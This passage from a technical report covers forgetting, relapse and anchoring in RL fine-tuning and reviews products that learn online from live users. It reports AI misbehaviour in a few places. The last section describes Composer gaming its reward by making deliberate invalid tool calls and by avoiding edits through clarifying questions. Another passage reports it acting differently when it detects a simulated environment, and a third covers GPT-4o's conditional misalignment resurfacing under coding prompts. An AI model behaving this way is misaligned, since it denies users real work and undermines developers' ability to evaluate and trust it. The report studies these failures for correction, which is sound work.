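The less often the original policy did the right thing, the weaker the anchor must be, and a weak anchor gives other skills little protection. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for language models. An anchor that lets the policy come close to the best possible reward pulls back strongly only after the probability of the best answers has shrunk exponentially.

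The direction of the divergence matters too. *ARMOR* (2026) examined a penalty that grows when a language model produces answers that are unlikely under the reference model. A model can keep this penalty small while losing many of the reference's good ways of reasoning, because the penalty counts only the answers the model still produces. In those tests, training became stable only when the penalty was so strong that the model could barely improve.

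Developers can relax the anchor over time. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, lowered its strength in a straight line to zero:

$$\beta_t = \beta_0\,\max\!\left(1-\frac{t}{T},\,0\right),$$

where $t$ counts steps in the live environment and $T$ is the length of the protected period. They tested this on six simulated robot tasks with 400,000 online steps and no old data. It had the best average final success and much smaller early collapses than existing methods. On the three tasks where they compared schedules, agents without an anchor collapsed early. A permanent anchor prevented most of this, but held back final performance where the starting policy was weak.

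They also tried different lengths for warm-start RL's initial phase, but none reliably prevented the early collapse. The anchor helped most when the original policy was good. When that policy had a low success rate, the anchor made little difference to the collapse because there was less performance to lose.

Annealing the anchor suits a policy with one task, which is all this experiment measured. Once the anchor's strength reaches zero, nothing protects abilities that the live task does not use.

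### Anchoring only some situations

The better solution is to apply the anchor to old situations and leave the failing ones free. Wołczyk and colleagues compared two penalties that differ only in this respect. Both penalize divergence from the original policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{B}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \pi_\theta}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big].$$

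The first, behavioural cloning, averages over a store $\mathcal{B}$ of situations from the original training. The second, kickstarting, averages over whatever situations the current policy meets. These are the results from 2024, in the three environments described earlier:

| Method | NetHack | Montezuma's Revenge | Four-stage robot task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarting | Best, rising from 5,000 points to over 10,000 | Underperformed | Underperformed |
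| Behavioural cloning | Second best, also above the old record | Best | Best, completing all four stages in 80% of attempts |
| EWC | Got worse after some training | Learned quickly but levelled off lower | Better than no protection |
| Replay of old episodes | Not usable with this on-policy method | Not usable with this on-policy method | Second best |

The NetHack policy was a slightly flawed copy of a good player, so its behaviour was worth keeping almost everywhere. In the other two tasks, the original policy had never learned the early stages, so kickstarting forced the agent to go on copying its mistakes there. Wołczyk and colleagues report that kickstarting failed completely in these two tasks. It would do the same with a policy that has a wrong goal, forcing the agent to copy its mistakes wherever that goal leads it to act badly.

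The CoinRun example shows how much a selective anchor slows a correction. Suppose that training holds the dodging logit fixed, and that the coin and dodging logits respond equally strongly to the weights. Each update then loses the part that would have changed dodging, and the coin logit keeps a fraction $1-\kappa^2$ of its progress, where $\kappa$ measures the interference. With $\kappa=-\tfrac12$ this fraction is three quarters, so the correction from 1% to 50% takes about 1,440 updates instead of 1,082, and dodging stays at 95% instead of falling to 66%. With $\kappa=-0.9$ the correction would take about five times as long as without the anchor, because the network barely separates the two skills.

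Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, built this idea into a policy-gradient method called locally constrained policy optimization (LCPO). Each update improves the live return as far as it can under one limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim W}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{before}}(x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{after}}(x))\big]\le c.$$

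$W$ contains stored situations whose context, such as the wind or the number of incoming requests, differs enough from that of the latest batch. The method uses them only to restrict the update and does not train on their old rewards. If it can't find enough such situations, it drops the restriction for that update.

In one small maze, the centre square was sometimes a trap, and the agent could see whether the trap was active. A plain policy-gradient agent learned to cross the centre while it was safe, but forgot this soon after the trap appeared. When the trap went away 12,000 rounds later, that agent needed about 2,000 rounds of training to recover, while the LCPO agent recovered almost immediately.

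In tests with simulated robots pushed by changing winds, LCPO also came closest to policies trained offline on all conditions at once. It kept its performance with as few as 500 stored situations, out of 8 to 20 million encountered. Online EWC did worse on a pendulum task even when the researchers tuned it separately for each wind pattern. On two real workloads from a computer cluster, LCPO's slowest responses were 38% and about 2% faster than the plain method's, though the plain method's results varied widely between runs.

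LCPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its behaviour just before that update, so small changes can still add up over many updates. It also preserves bad behaviour in other contexts until the agent encounters them again in live experience.

### A separate expert for each environment

A policy that trains in only one environment cannot forget it. Hamadanian and colleagues used this fact in their 2022 framework for learning in live computer systems. They tested it mainly on a simulated service that sends a duplicate request to a second server when the first is slow. Every half second, the policy chooses either to wait 3 to 300 milliseconds before duplicating or not to duplicate. Too short a wait overloads the servers. The best choice depends on the workload, which changes over time.

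A detector identifies the current workload from the rate and size of incoming requests. When it finds a new workload, the framework starts a single period of exploration and trains a new expert, a policy used only for that workload. When a known workload returns, its expert takes over. If any queue exceeds 50 requests, a safety monitor switches to a fallback policy that stops all duplicates until every queue is below 3.

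With the same safeguards and exploration but no separate experts, a single policy learned workload B, moved on to others and had forgotten B by the time it came back. Giving that policy the workload's features as extra inputs helped when workloads alternated very quickly, because every stretch of training then contained a mixture, but not when each workload lasted as long as it took to learn. The experts remained effective when the detector was wrong 10% of the time. On a real workload that changed slowly over a day, the framework beat the single policy by 22% on average.

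A generic change detector did much worse. It learns to predict how the system will respond and declares a new environment when its predictions fail. In a noisy system, predictions often fail when nothing has changed, and a gradual drift has no clear moment of change. With its default settings, the detector created hundreds of policies. Even after the researchers tuned it, it failed to separate busy from quiet periods on a workload that changed abruptly but often, because it assumes that each condition lasts a minimum time. The better detector relied on the engineers' knowledge of which two features mattered.

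Separate experts share nothing, so each must learn its workload from scratch. To correct a deployed policy, developers could start the new expert as a copy of that policy, which would keep its skills, and use the copy only in conditions where the original fails.

### A small module over a frozen policy

There is no need to copy the whole policy if a small added component is enough to correct its behaviour. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, the original behaviour model proposes several actions, and a critic that keeps learning picks the one it rates highest. When the behaviour model went on imitating the agent's own experience after the old data were gone, performance collapsed at every weight on the imitation term from a tenth to ten times the default. When the model was frozen immediately, the final success rate was 85% on one robot task and 71% on another, compared with 40% and 19% when imitation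 never stopped.

Freezing works only if the frozen model can represent many different good actions. Replacing it with a simpler model that spreads its choices around a single action made performance collapse, even without imitation. The frozen model also limits what the critic can correct. If the model proposes the right action 1% of the time, 32 proposals include it at least once in about 28% of cases. A critic that ranks actions correctly can turn this into a large immediate gain, but it cannot help if the model never proposes the right action.

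Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCorrect*, added new behaviour to a frozen policy that controlled a real robot arm. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset nudged the arm when it was about to fail. The system then used ten corrected runs per failure and five successful ones to train an adapter of about 10,000 weights and a gate that determines at each moment whether to apply it. The training was supervised and used no reward. The table gives average success rates over four tasks, such as pouring and inserting a part. For each task, the corrections covered three hard positions inside the normal workspace and one unfamiliar case.

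| Version | 30 ordinary positions | Corrected hard positions | Corrected unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 49.8% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Adapter and gate | 65.0% | 85.8% | 77.5% |
| Adapter without the gate | 54.2% | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| Adapter and gate, without the successful runs | 55.8% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Whole policy retrained | 57.5% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Whole policy retrained, without the successful runs | 36.7% | 90.8% | 87.5% |

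Retraining the whole policy fixed the chosen failures best, but the gated adapter did better over the whole workspace. The successful runs protected ordinary performance but weakened the correction in the unfamiliar case. The gate also worked poorly when two nearby positions needed corrections in different directions. In one such pair, the adapter applied the wrong correction, and the robot succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

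Using a small adapter doesn't by itself guarantee that the old abilities are protected. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* reports that adapters greatly reduced forgetting in robot models, but Marek and colleagues found that an adapter learned less mathematics than full training and forgot more. An adapter restricts the kinds of change that training can make, but without a gate its changes still apply in every situation.

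### Knowing where the old behaviour was right

Selective anchors, detectors and gates all need a signal that separates the situations to protect from the ones to correct. LCPO uses a distance between contexts, and the cluster framework uses features chosen by engineers. FlowCorrect trains its gate on the moments when a person stepped in. These interventions are direct judgements of the old behaviour, but collecting them requires someone to be watching.

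The live reward can replace the observer in controlling when a correction takes effect. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) first records the average reward that a frozen policy earns on an undamaged robot. A correcting module then has almost no effect while a running average of the live reward remains near that level, and gradually takes effect if it stays lower. This shows when the policy is failing, but not which decision is at fault. *CANDO* (2026) trains its gate from a critic, which can judge single decisions if its predictions are accurate. However, an agent with a wrong goal may have a critic with the same error. The CoinRun agent's critic, for example, predicted reward at the end of the level regardless of the coin.

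Developers could also use outcomes to choose which stored situations to include in an anchor. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains an agent to copy a backup controller only in situations where the controller stepped in and the episode then succeeded. An anchor could likewise include only situations where the original policy acted and succeeded according to a trusted score. The CoinRun agent's original levels would qualify even though it was pursuing the wrong goal, because running right was the correct action there.

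Even good labels are not enough if the network cannot distinguish the two kinds of situation. If the CoinRun network does not represent the coin, it processes a level with the coin ahead almost the same way as one with the coin behind, so an anchor that preserves running right in the first also preserves it in the second. By the formula above, little progress remains when $\kappa$ is near 1, so the network has to learn to detect the coin before a selective anchor can work.

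The original policy may also be the wrong reference. Li, Ni and colleagues, in *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem*, compared methods that preserve the old policy with methods that replay the old data, over 63 combinations of dataset and initial training. Their rule was to preserve the old policy or the old data, whichever had the higher average return. It predicted the outcome correctly in 45 cases and was completely wrong in 3. The agents were off-policy. Because the rule uses one average for a whole task, it can favor a policy that does well in most situations but badly in the one that needs correcting.

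## Why can a corrected failure return while updates continue?

A corrected failure can return because the updates may have made the old behaviour less likely without removing it from the network. Once the policy stops failing, it also produces almost no data to maintain the correction while other updates keep changing the weights. Noisy updates, a critic that lags behind the policy and oscillation between policies can also bring a failure back. A relapse can end by itself, because the returning failures supply the data needed to correct them again.

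### Three ways for the score to fall

An operator who watches a chart of average reward may see three kinds of fall, which call for different responses.

| Pattern | When it starts | What gets worse | If updates continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial dip | With the first updates, before they have corrected the failure | Often skills that worked at deployment | The score recovers |
| Relapse | After the failure has become rare | The corrected behaviour | The failure becomes rare again |
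| Lasting collapse | At any time | Often several skills at once | The score stays low |

Reward dipped temporarily when Brown and Young's maze agents switched goals. Some agents showed no dip, because the new goal had a colour or shape that they already pursued. The NetHack agents described earlier show a lasting collapse. The two can look identical at first. On the simulated kitchen task, it became clear only after later updates that the early fall was permanent.

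Average reward can also hide a relapse. If only 5% of episodes can trigger the failure, and an episode earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, a complete relapse lowers the average from about 1 to 0.95. Operators therefore need to measure the failure rate separately in the situations that can trigger the failure.

### The old goal may still be there

Brown and Young's model of their maze agents explains how an old goal survives training on a new one. The value an agent gives an object is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises the value of the rewarded object until it reaches $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the weight of the bonus for random choices. Suppose the agent first learns to reach a blue diamond, then a red cross, in mazes that contain no other object. If each colour and shape has its own separate value, the second stage changes only the values of red and cross.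 Both objects end up worth $1/\tau$, so an agent that meets them together does not prefer the new goal. With the fitted $\tau$ of 0.698, it would go for each about 45% of the time and for neither otherwise.

Real agents differ from this simple case because some colours and shapes affect them more strongly than others. On average, though, the 96 agents trained on two goals kept a lasting preference for the first goal's features. The model predicted these agents' choices fairly well even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with a single goal, which supports the idea that goals accumulate during training.

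A relapse is easier when a correction overrides the old goal without removing it. If the correction mostly adds a pull towards the coin and leaves the pull towards the wall in place, a later update only has to weaken the first pull for the old behaviour to return. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks that had learned an artificial grammar soon stopped using some of its rules when trained further on a version without them. When trained on the original grammar again, they relearned several levels of the deleted rules faster than a new network would, though this advantage shrank as the fine-tuning in between grew longer. The training was supervised, but the result suggests that a recent correction is easier to undo than an old one.

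A correction may also cover only some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and harmful answers to the standard test questions almost vanished. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code data, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. That is roughly 10 answers in 2,400, enough to show that some of the behaviour survived but too few to measure its rate precisely.

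Mixing the two kinds of data in one training run left far more of the harmful behavior in place. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 90% insecure code gave harmful answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% of them when the coding instruction was added.

These corrections were supervised. For a correction by reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found context-dependent misalignment in a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains on a reward derived from people's judgements. When live traffic moves back towards a context that the correction never reached, the failure reappears even though the latest updates have not undone the correction.

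### Success removes the evidence

Suppose 5% of live episodes can trigger a failure, the corrected policy still fails in 1% of those, and each update uses a batch of 64 episodes. An episode then fails with probability $0.05\times0.01 = 0.0005$, and the probability that a batch contains no failure is

$$(1-0.0005)^{64} \approx 0.97.$$

Only about one batch in 32 contains a failure. A typical batch includes about three episodes that could have triggered the failure, but successful episodes change the policy little once the critic predicts their return. If the critic predicts the average return correctly, failed episodes supply about 99% of the corrective update at this failure rate.

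Updates from the other episodes meanwhile go on moving the shared weights. In the two-choice model, let $q$ be the share of episodes that can trigger the failure, and suppose that interference from the rest lowers the logit $\theta$ of the right action by $d$ per update. Then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \alpha\Delta\,q\,p(1-p) - d.$$

With $\alpha\Delta = 0.1$ and $q = 0.05$, the corrective push is only 0.00005 per update when the policy fails 1% of the time. It grows as failures become more common, up to 0.00125 at a failure rate of 50%. The outcome depends on the drift $d$:

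- If $d$ is 0.0005, failures rise from 1% to about 11% of the triggering episodes, where the push balances the drift.
- If $d$ stays above 0.00125, the push can never catch up and the failure returns for good.
- If the drift stops after a while, for instance because the mix of live episodes changes, the policy recovers.

Recovery is usually faster than the original correction because the policy still does the right thing fairly often. In this model, going from 50% back to 90% takes about 2,700 updates, while the original correction from 1% to 90% took about 24,000.

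Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) described the problem early in deep reinforcement learning, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They studied deep Q-networks, which learn a value for each action instead of following a policy gradient. In one game, a player on a slope earns more for standing higher, but the episode ends if it goes too far and falls off. The agent soon learned to stop in time, but with further training it moved right whatever its position and kept falling off the top. In a second game, balancing a pole on a cart, the agent settled at a constant failure rate, even though a perfect policy never drops the pole.

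These agents learned from a store of past experience. Once the policy avoided the edge, falls became a tiny share of that store, and the network's estimates for the edge could drift. Sampling the falls more often did not help. Lipton and colleagues had more success with a second network that predicted whether a fall was near and lowered the reward accordingly. It trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe situations from its own stores, so dangerous situations did not become a smaller share of its training data as the agent improved. On the slope, agents with this network eventually stopped falling. In the video game Seaquest, they scored more than agents without it but lost lives about as often.

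Ferguson and Law (2018) saw a similar pattern in a policy-gradient agent. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, they trained a simulated car with PPO to reach a target while avoiding walls and a moving opponent, but it still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. They suspected that it was forgetting about crashes as crashes became rarer, so they stored the starting positions of episodes that had ended badly and sometimes began new episodes there. The agent then drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve.

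Forgetting may not explain all of those crashes. The car's position readings ranged from 0 to 1 and carried random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, so even a good driver would sometimes misjudge a gap. Ferguson and Law also reported average reward, which combines crashes with the time taken to reach the target, so a slower, safer driver can score the same as a faster one that crashes more.

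Replay protected old skills in several experiments described earlier but failed in these two, perhaps because replaying a crash adds examples of failure, while a driver may have to act well before the crash to avoid it. Lipton and colleagues found that their danger network helped in the pole game only when it gave warning early enough. A warning about five moves ahead was too late to save the pole.

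### One bad update

A single noisy update can also undo a correction. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, took 600 policies for controlling simulated robots, trained with three algorithms including PPO. They made 1,000 copies of each policy, applied one update to each copy and measured its return. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its usual value. The copies all started from the same position in an unchanged environment, so the update alone caused the fall.

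The failing robots could still walk. In the TD3 policies studied more closely, they collected reward at the same rate as the successful copies until a sudden misstep. Some then fell, which ended the episode, and others got stuck and sometimes recovered. Policies with the same average return also differed greatly in how often an update broke them, so a corrected policy can score well and still have a sizeable chance of failing after the next update. Rahn and colleagues found similar variation in Atari games, so the effect is not limited to robots that must keep their balance. They measured what one update does but not how long the loss lasts.

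A critic that lags behind the policy can make such updates more likely, because its value estimates reflect earlier versions of the policy. In CoinRun, for example, it may still predict reward at the right-hand wall after the policy has learned to turn back for coins.

In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tested how well the critic tracks such changes. They applied 10,000 single updates to PPO agents on four simulated robots and compared each resulting return with the critic's prediction. The correlation was 0.74 for HalfCheetah, a running robot, about 0.5 for two others and only 0.20 for Walker2D, a two-legged walker. They then replaced the critic with one that predicts a distribution of returns, and penalized situations where that distribution had extreme tails. In Walker2D, this reduced the spread of returns after an update from 799 to 196. In HalfCheetah, where the ordinary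 critic already predicted returns well, the same change increased the spread from 265 to 413.

The results fit the idea that a poor critic makes updates erratic, though four robots are too few to confirm it. The penalty may also stabilize training in ways unrelated to the critic's accuracy. Larger steps magnify the noise from either source.

### Policy oscillation

Oscillation is repeated switching between policies, and it can continue forever even without noise. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. An agent chooses left or right once, then passes through two more states. Going left earns 0 in total and going right earns 2, so right is always better. But the critic has too few parameters, so it has to give the first state on each path the same value as the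 second state on the other.

| Policy in use | What the critic learns on that path | Its estimate for going left | Its estimate for going right | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | First state 0, second state 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Right | First state 2, second state 3 | 3 | 2 | Left |

The critic's predictions are exact for the path the agent is taking but wrong for the path it has stopped taking, so each policy looks better while the other is in use. The same can happen after a correction. A CoinRun agent that now fetches coins seldom reaches the wall, so the critic's prediction there can drift until going to the wall looks better again.

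A small change to the example turns oscillation into lasting collapse. On the left path, the agent loses 1 and then gains 1. If it gains 1 first and then loses 1, the total is still 0, but going left looks better whichever policy is in use, so the agent settles on the worse policy. Young and Sutton report the same kinds of failure with neural networks.

Their agent switches completely to whatever looks best, while a policy gradient moves in steps. Wagner's *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* shows that a certain kind of policy gradient becomes a complete switch as its step size grows without limit. On this view, the policy oscillates because it repeatedly overshoots. In one of Wagner's examples, the policy cannot tell two decisions apart, and it earns a reward of 1 only for going left at the first and right at the second. If the policy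 goes left with probability $p$, its expected return is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = \tfrac12$. An agent that switches completely alternates between always left and always right, so it never earns the reward.

For the logistic policy used in this report's other examples, each exact gradient update near the best point multiplies the remaining error in the logit by

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{8}.$$

When the step size $\alpha$ is below 8, the policy approaches the best point from one side. Between 8 and 16, it overshoots by less each time and still settles. Above 16 it never settles, and at 20 it alternates between going left 30% of the time and 70% of the time.

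A policy can oscillate without large movements in its weights. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes "chattering", in which the weights converge to a boundary between two policies while the policy keeps switching. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) attributes oscillation mainly to aggressive updates, errors in sampling and updating, and a restricted choice of policies.

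How much oscillation matters in large networks is uncertain. Researchers long cited Tetris, where agents improved quickly and then got much worse, as the standard example, but Wagner's experiments with the game pointed mainly to numerical instability. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), which studies rapid changes in an agent's preferred actions, also considers oscillation an unlikely cause of those changes, because its networks should be large enough to represent any value function reasonably well. But the small examples depend on a critic or policy that cannot tell situations apart, and a large network that never learned to detect the coin could have the same weakness.

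### How often do corrected answers go wrong again?

The most direct counts of relapse come from language models. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested it at eight points during training. On a set of olympiad problems, up to 32.3% went from right to wrong at least once between one test and the next. The final model solved 39.7% of the set, but the model had solved 58.7% at some point during training, so about a third of the problems it had ever solved were wrong at the end.

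Some of these changes reflect chance. Li and colleagues removed randomness in sampling by always taking the model's most probable next word, but a tiny change in the weights can still alter one word and with it the rest of an answer. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, their model was right at some point on 74.7% of the questions and at the end on 33.8%. Random guessing at each of the eight tests would produce a right answer at least once on 90% of the questions. The 52.5% figure for the AMC, a school mathematics contest, comes from a set of questions that Li and colleagues considered too small for another of their comparisons. The olympiad result is the strongest of the three because guessing seldom solves such problems.

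Eight tests are too few to show how many updates a relapse lasts. The robot experiments can't show this either, because they examine one update at a time. To time a relapse, a study would have to test the corrected policy on the same situations after every few updates, and none of these studies did so.

### Telling a relapse from a change in the environment

Failures can become more common without any change in the policy. The overall failure rate is the share of episodes that can trigger the failure, $q$, times the failure rate within those episodes, $f$. If $q$ rises from 5% to 25% while $f$ stays at 1%, the overall failure rate rises fivefold. A relapse raises $f$, but harder triggering situations also raise it, so an operator needs a further test to tell the two apart.

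To test whether later updates brought the failure back, an operator can save a copy of the policy just after the correction and run it on the same current situations as the live version. This follows the logic of Rahn and colleagues' experiment, which held everything except the update fixed.

| Saved corrected version | Live version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Relapse: later updates undid the correction |
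| Fails | Fails | The environment changed, or the correction never covered this situation |
| Fails | Succeeds | The environment changed and the live version has adapted |

The operator can then tell the two explanations in the middle row apart by running both versions on stored situations from the time of the correction. If both versions still succeed on them, the current situations are new to the policy. For a robot or a game, the operator needs to recreate the situation in a simulator, but for a chatbot the stored conversation may be enough.

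Stored situations also reduce the need for live data. If 5% of live episodes can trigger the failure, collecting 1,000 of them takes about 20,000 episodes, or more than 300 batches of 64. A stored set provides them immediately, without exposing users to the failures.

A corrected policy may still fail occasionally, so a few failures do not prove a relapse. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 runs produces four or more failures about 2% of the time. An operator who treats four or more failures as an alarm and repeats the test after each of 50 updates should expect about one false alarm. Repeating the test on the same version with fresh runs, before changing anything, rules out most false alarms.

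## What have products that keep learning from their users shown?

Several companies update policies on live data from their customers. Most report improvements, but one also describes two faults that its model learned from the updates. More updates on the same reward would have made both worse. All results below are the companies' own figures. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the most detail.

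### Cursor Tab: fewer unwanted suggestions

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Cursor wanted to correct the model because it showed too many suggestions that people rejected (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Cursor could have hidden weak suggestions with a separate filter, but preferred to change the model itself with policy-gradient updates.

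Each suggestion is a complete episode, so its return is a single reward. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability $a$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,a - 0.25\,(1-a) = a - 0.25.$$

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

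In the two-choice model, the speed of correction depends on the reward gap between suggesting and staying silent, $a-0.25$. A suggestion with a 5% chance of acceptance has a gap of 0.2 in favour of silence, while one with a 24% chance has a gap of 0.01 and takes twenty times as long to suppress. Silence is also hard to unlearn. Its reward is always 0, so under the plain formula it produces no update. A model that has almost stopped making some kind of suggestion therefore gets little evidence if programmers start to want that kind.

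Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so roughly 25 to 33 million arrive in each 1.5- to 2-hour update cycle, which allows very large batches.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the updates seem to have removed mostly unwanted ones. Jain does not say how many updates this took.

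### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens (words or pieces of words).
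2. A data pipeline turns these responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates an adjustment to all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the adjusted model on its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), one of the test suites, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of the company's own engineers, and the median task changes 181 lines.

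The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that even with such data the live objective is noisy and needs large batches, and that older data would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Each version takes five hours, which allows fewer than five updates a day. The two-choice model needs 1,082 updates to go from 1% to 50%, which would take about 225 days at that pace. Steps ten times larger would cut this to about 22 days. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano says that live training has to take very large steps. The large batches help keep the noise in such steps tolerable.

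Cassano also says live training cannot create a good model from scratch, because people will not use a bad one and so will not produce feedback. In a simulator, Cursor can compare many attempts at the same task, but with a live user it gets only one. Cursor therefore does most of its reinforcement learning in simulation. Live training has the advantage of real users, whom a simulator imitates badly. Cassano adds that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behaves differently there.

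Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample size, duration or margin of error, and the changes in the two measures of quality are small.

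### Lyft: updating the value of a driver

Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders also learns from live results, but it updates a value function instead of following a policy gradient. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, define the value $V(s)$ as what an available driver can expect to earn from a given place and time, $s$. After each trip, the system moves this estimate towards what happened:

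$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the fare, discounted for time, $d$ is the length of the trip, $s'$ is the driver's situation at the destination, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A driver who waits earns nothing, so the value of waiting in that place falls a little every four seconds. Every few seconds, the system pairs riders and drivers to maximize the total benefit, including each trip's effect on the driver's future earnings. This makes trips to areas short of drivers more attractive.

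The estimates rose and fell with conditions. In Miami they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when there were many riders and few drivers, and returned to about that level during the last two days of the week.

Lyft evaluated the new method with a switchback test, turning it on and off for everyone in a region at randomly assigned times. An ordinary A/B test would not have worked, because both groups of riders would have drawn on the same drivers. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so each period had to be longer than four hours, and the analysts discarded data from around the switches.

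With the new method on, requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, cancellations by riders fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using its internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. It introduced the method everywhere in 2021.

The test compared the new method with the old matching algorithm, so its result combines the benefits of planning ahead and continued learning. Separating them would have required testing a version with fixed driver values. The Cursor Tab figures have the same limitation, although Behdin and colleagues use both products as evidence for never-ending learning.

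Live updates also did not make up for a faulty design. An early version of Lyft's method left out some complexities of the market and recommended poor matches in a nontrivial number of cases. The full system has to handle cancellations, several types of ride, and drivers who are assigned their next rider before dropping off the current one.

### Slower loops in sales and shopping

Two systems reported since mid-2026 learn over weeks instead of hours. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a model at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto that ranks potential customers to show sales staff whom to contact first. Each month the company deploys the model, waits 30 days to see who buys, then trains it further with a reduced learning rate and a penalty that limits drift. In a 160-day test covering 16.5 million potential customers in two provinces, conversions rose by 4.7% and 8.7%. The smaller gain is only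 just statistically significant ($p = 0.047$). The advantage grew as the loop collected more data, as one would expect if the continued training helped.

The reward has a weakness for correction, however. A customer who buys $\tau$ days after the model ranked them at position $k$ earns it

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\left(1-\frac{\tau}{30}\right),$$

and one who does not buy earns it 0. A buyer whom the model wrongly placed 10,000th therefore counts for less than 8% of what the same buyer would count for in first place. Such buyers are the clearest evidence of a ranking mistake, and they carry the least weight. SalesLoop borrows from GRPO the idea of scoring each example against its batch, but it fits a ranking to these scores and does not sample actions, so it is only indirect evidence about policy gradients.

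Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform, retrains the policy that coordinates its recommendation models once a week. The *MARS Technical Report* (2026) says that the system has run continuously for three months, and that two-week tests give the new and existing policies 5% of the traffic each. Both groups use the same recommendation models, so the test isolates the effect of the policy. But the margins of error don't account for the similarity between sales on successive days, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

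### Two faults that Composer learned from its users

Composer acts through tool calls, short commands that make the editor read a file or run a program. Some of these calls are invalid, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained one. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward.

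They describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the policy gradient can produce them without any plan. Suppose that a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. On a hard task, most updates make attempting less probable. The probabilities have to add up to one, so the broken call gains what the attempt loses, although no update ever rewards it. Counting a broken call as a failure reverses this:

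| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average reward for attempting | Behaviour favoured when Cursor discards broken calls | Lead of attempting when a broken call earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | Attempting | 1.6 |
| 20% | −0.6 | Broken call | 0.4 |
| 5% | −0.9 | Broken call | 0.1 |

Cursor began including broken calls as negative examples. Under the old rule, further updates would have made broken calls on hard tasks even more common.

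The other fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so code that it did not write could not count against it. Cursor wants Composer to ask such questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses that edited code began to fall, and would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable. Jackson and colleagues do not describe the quirk or the change in detail.

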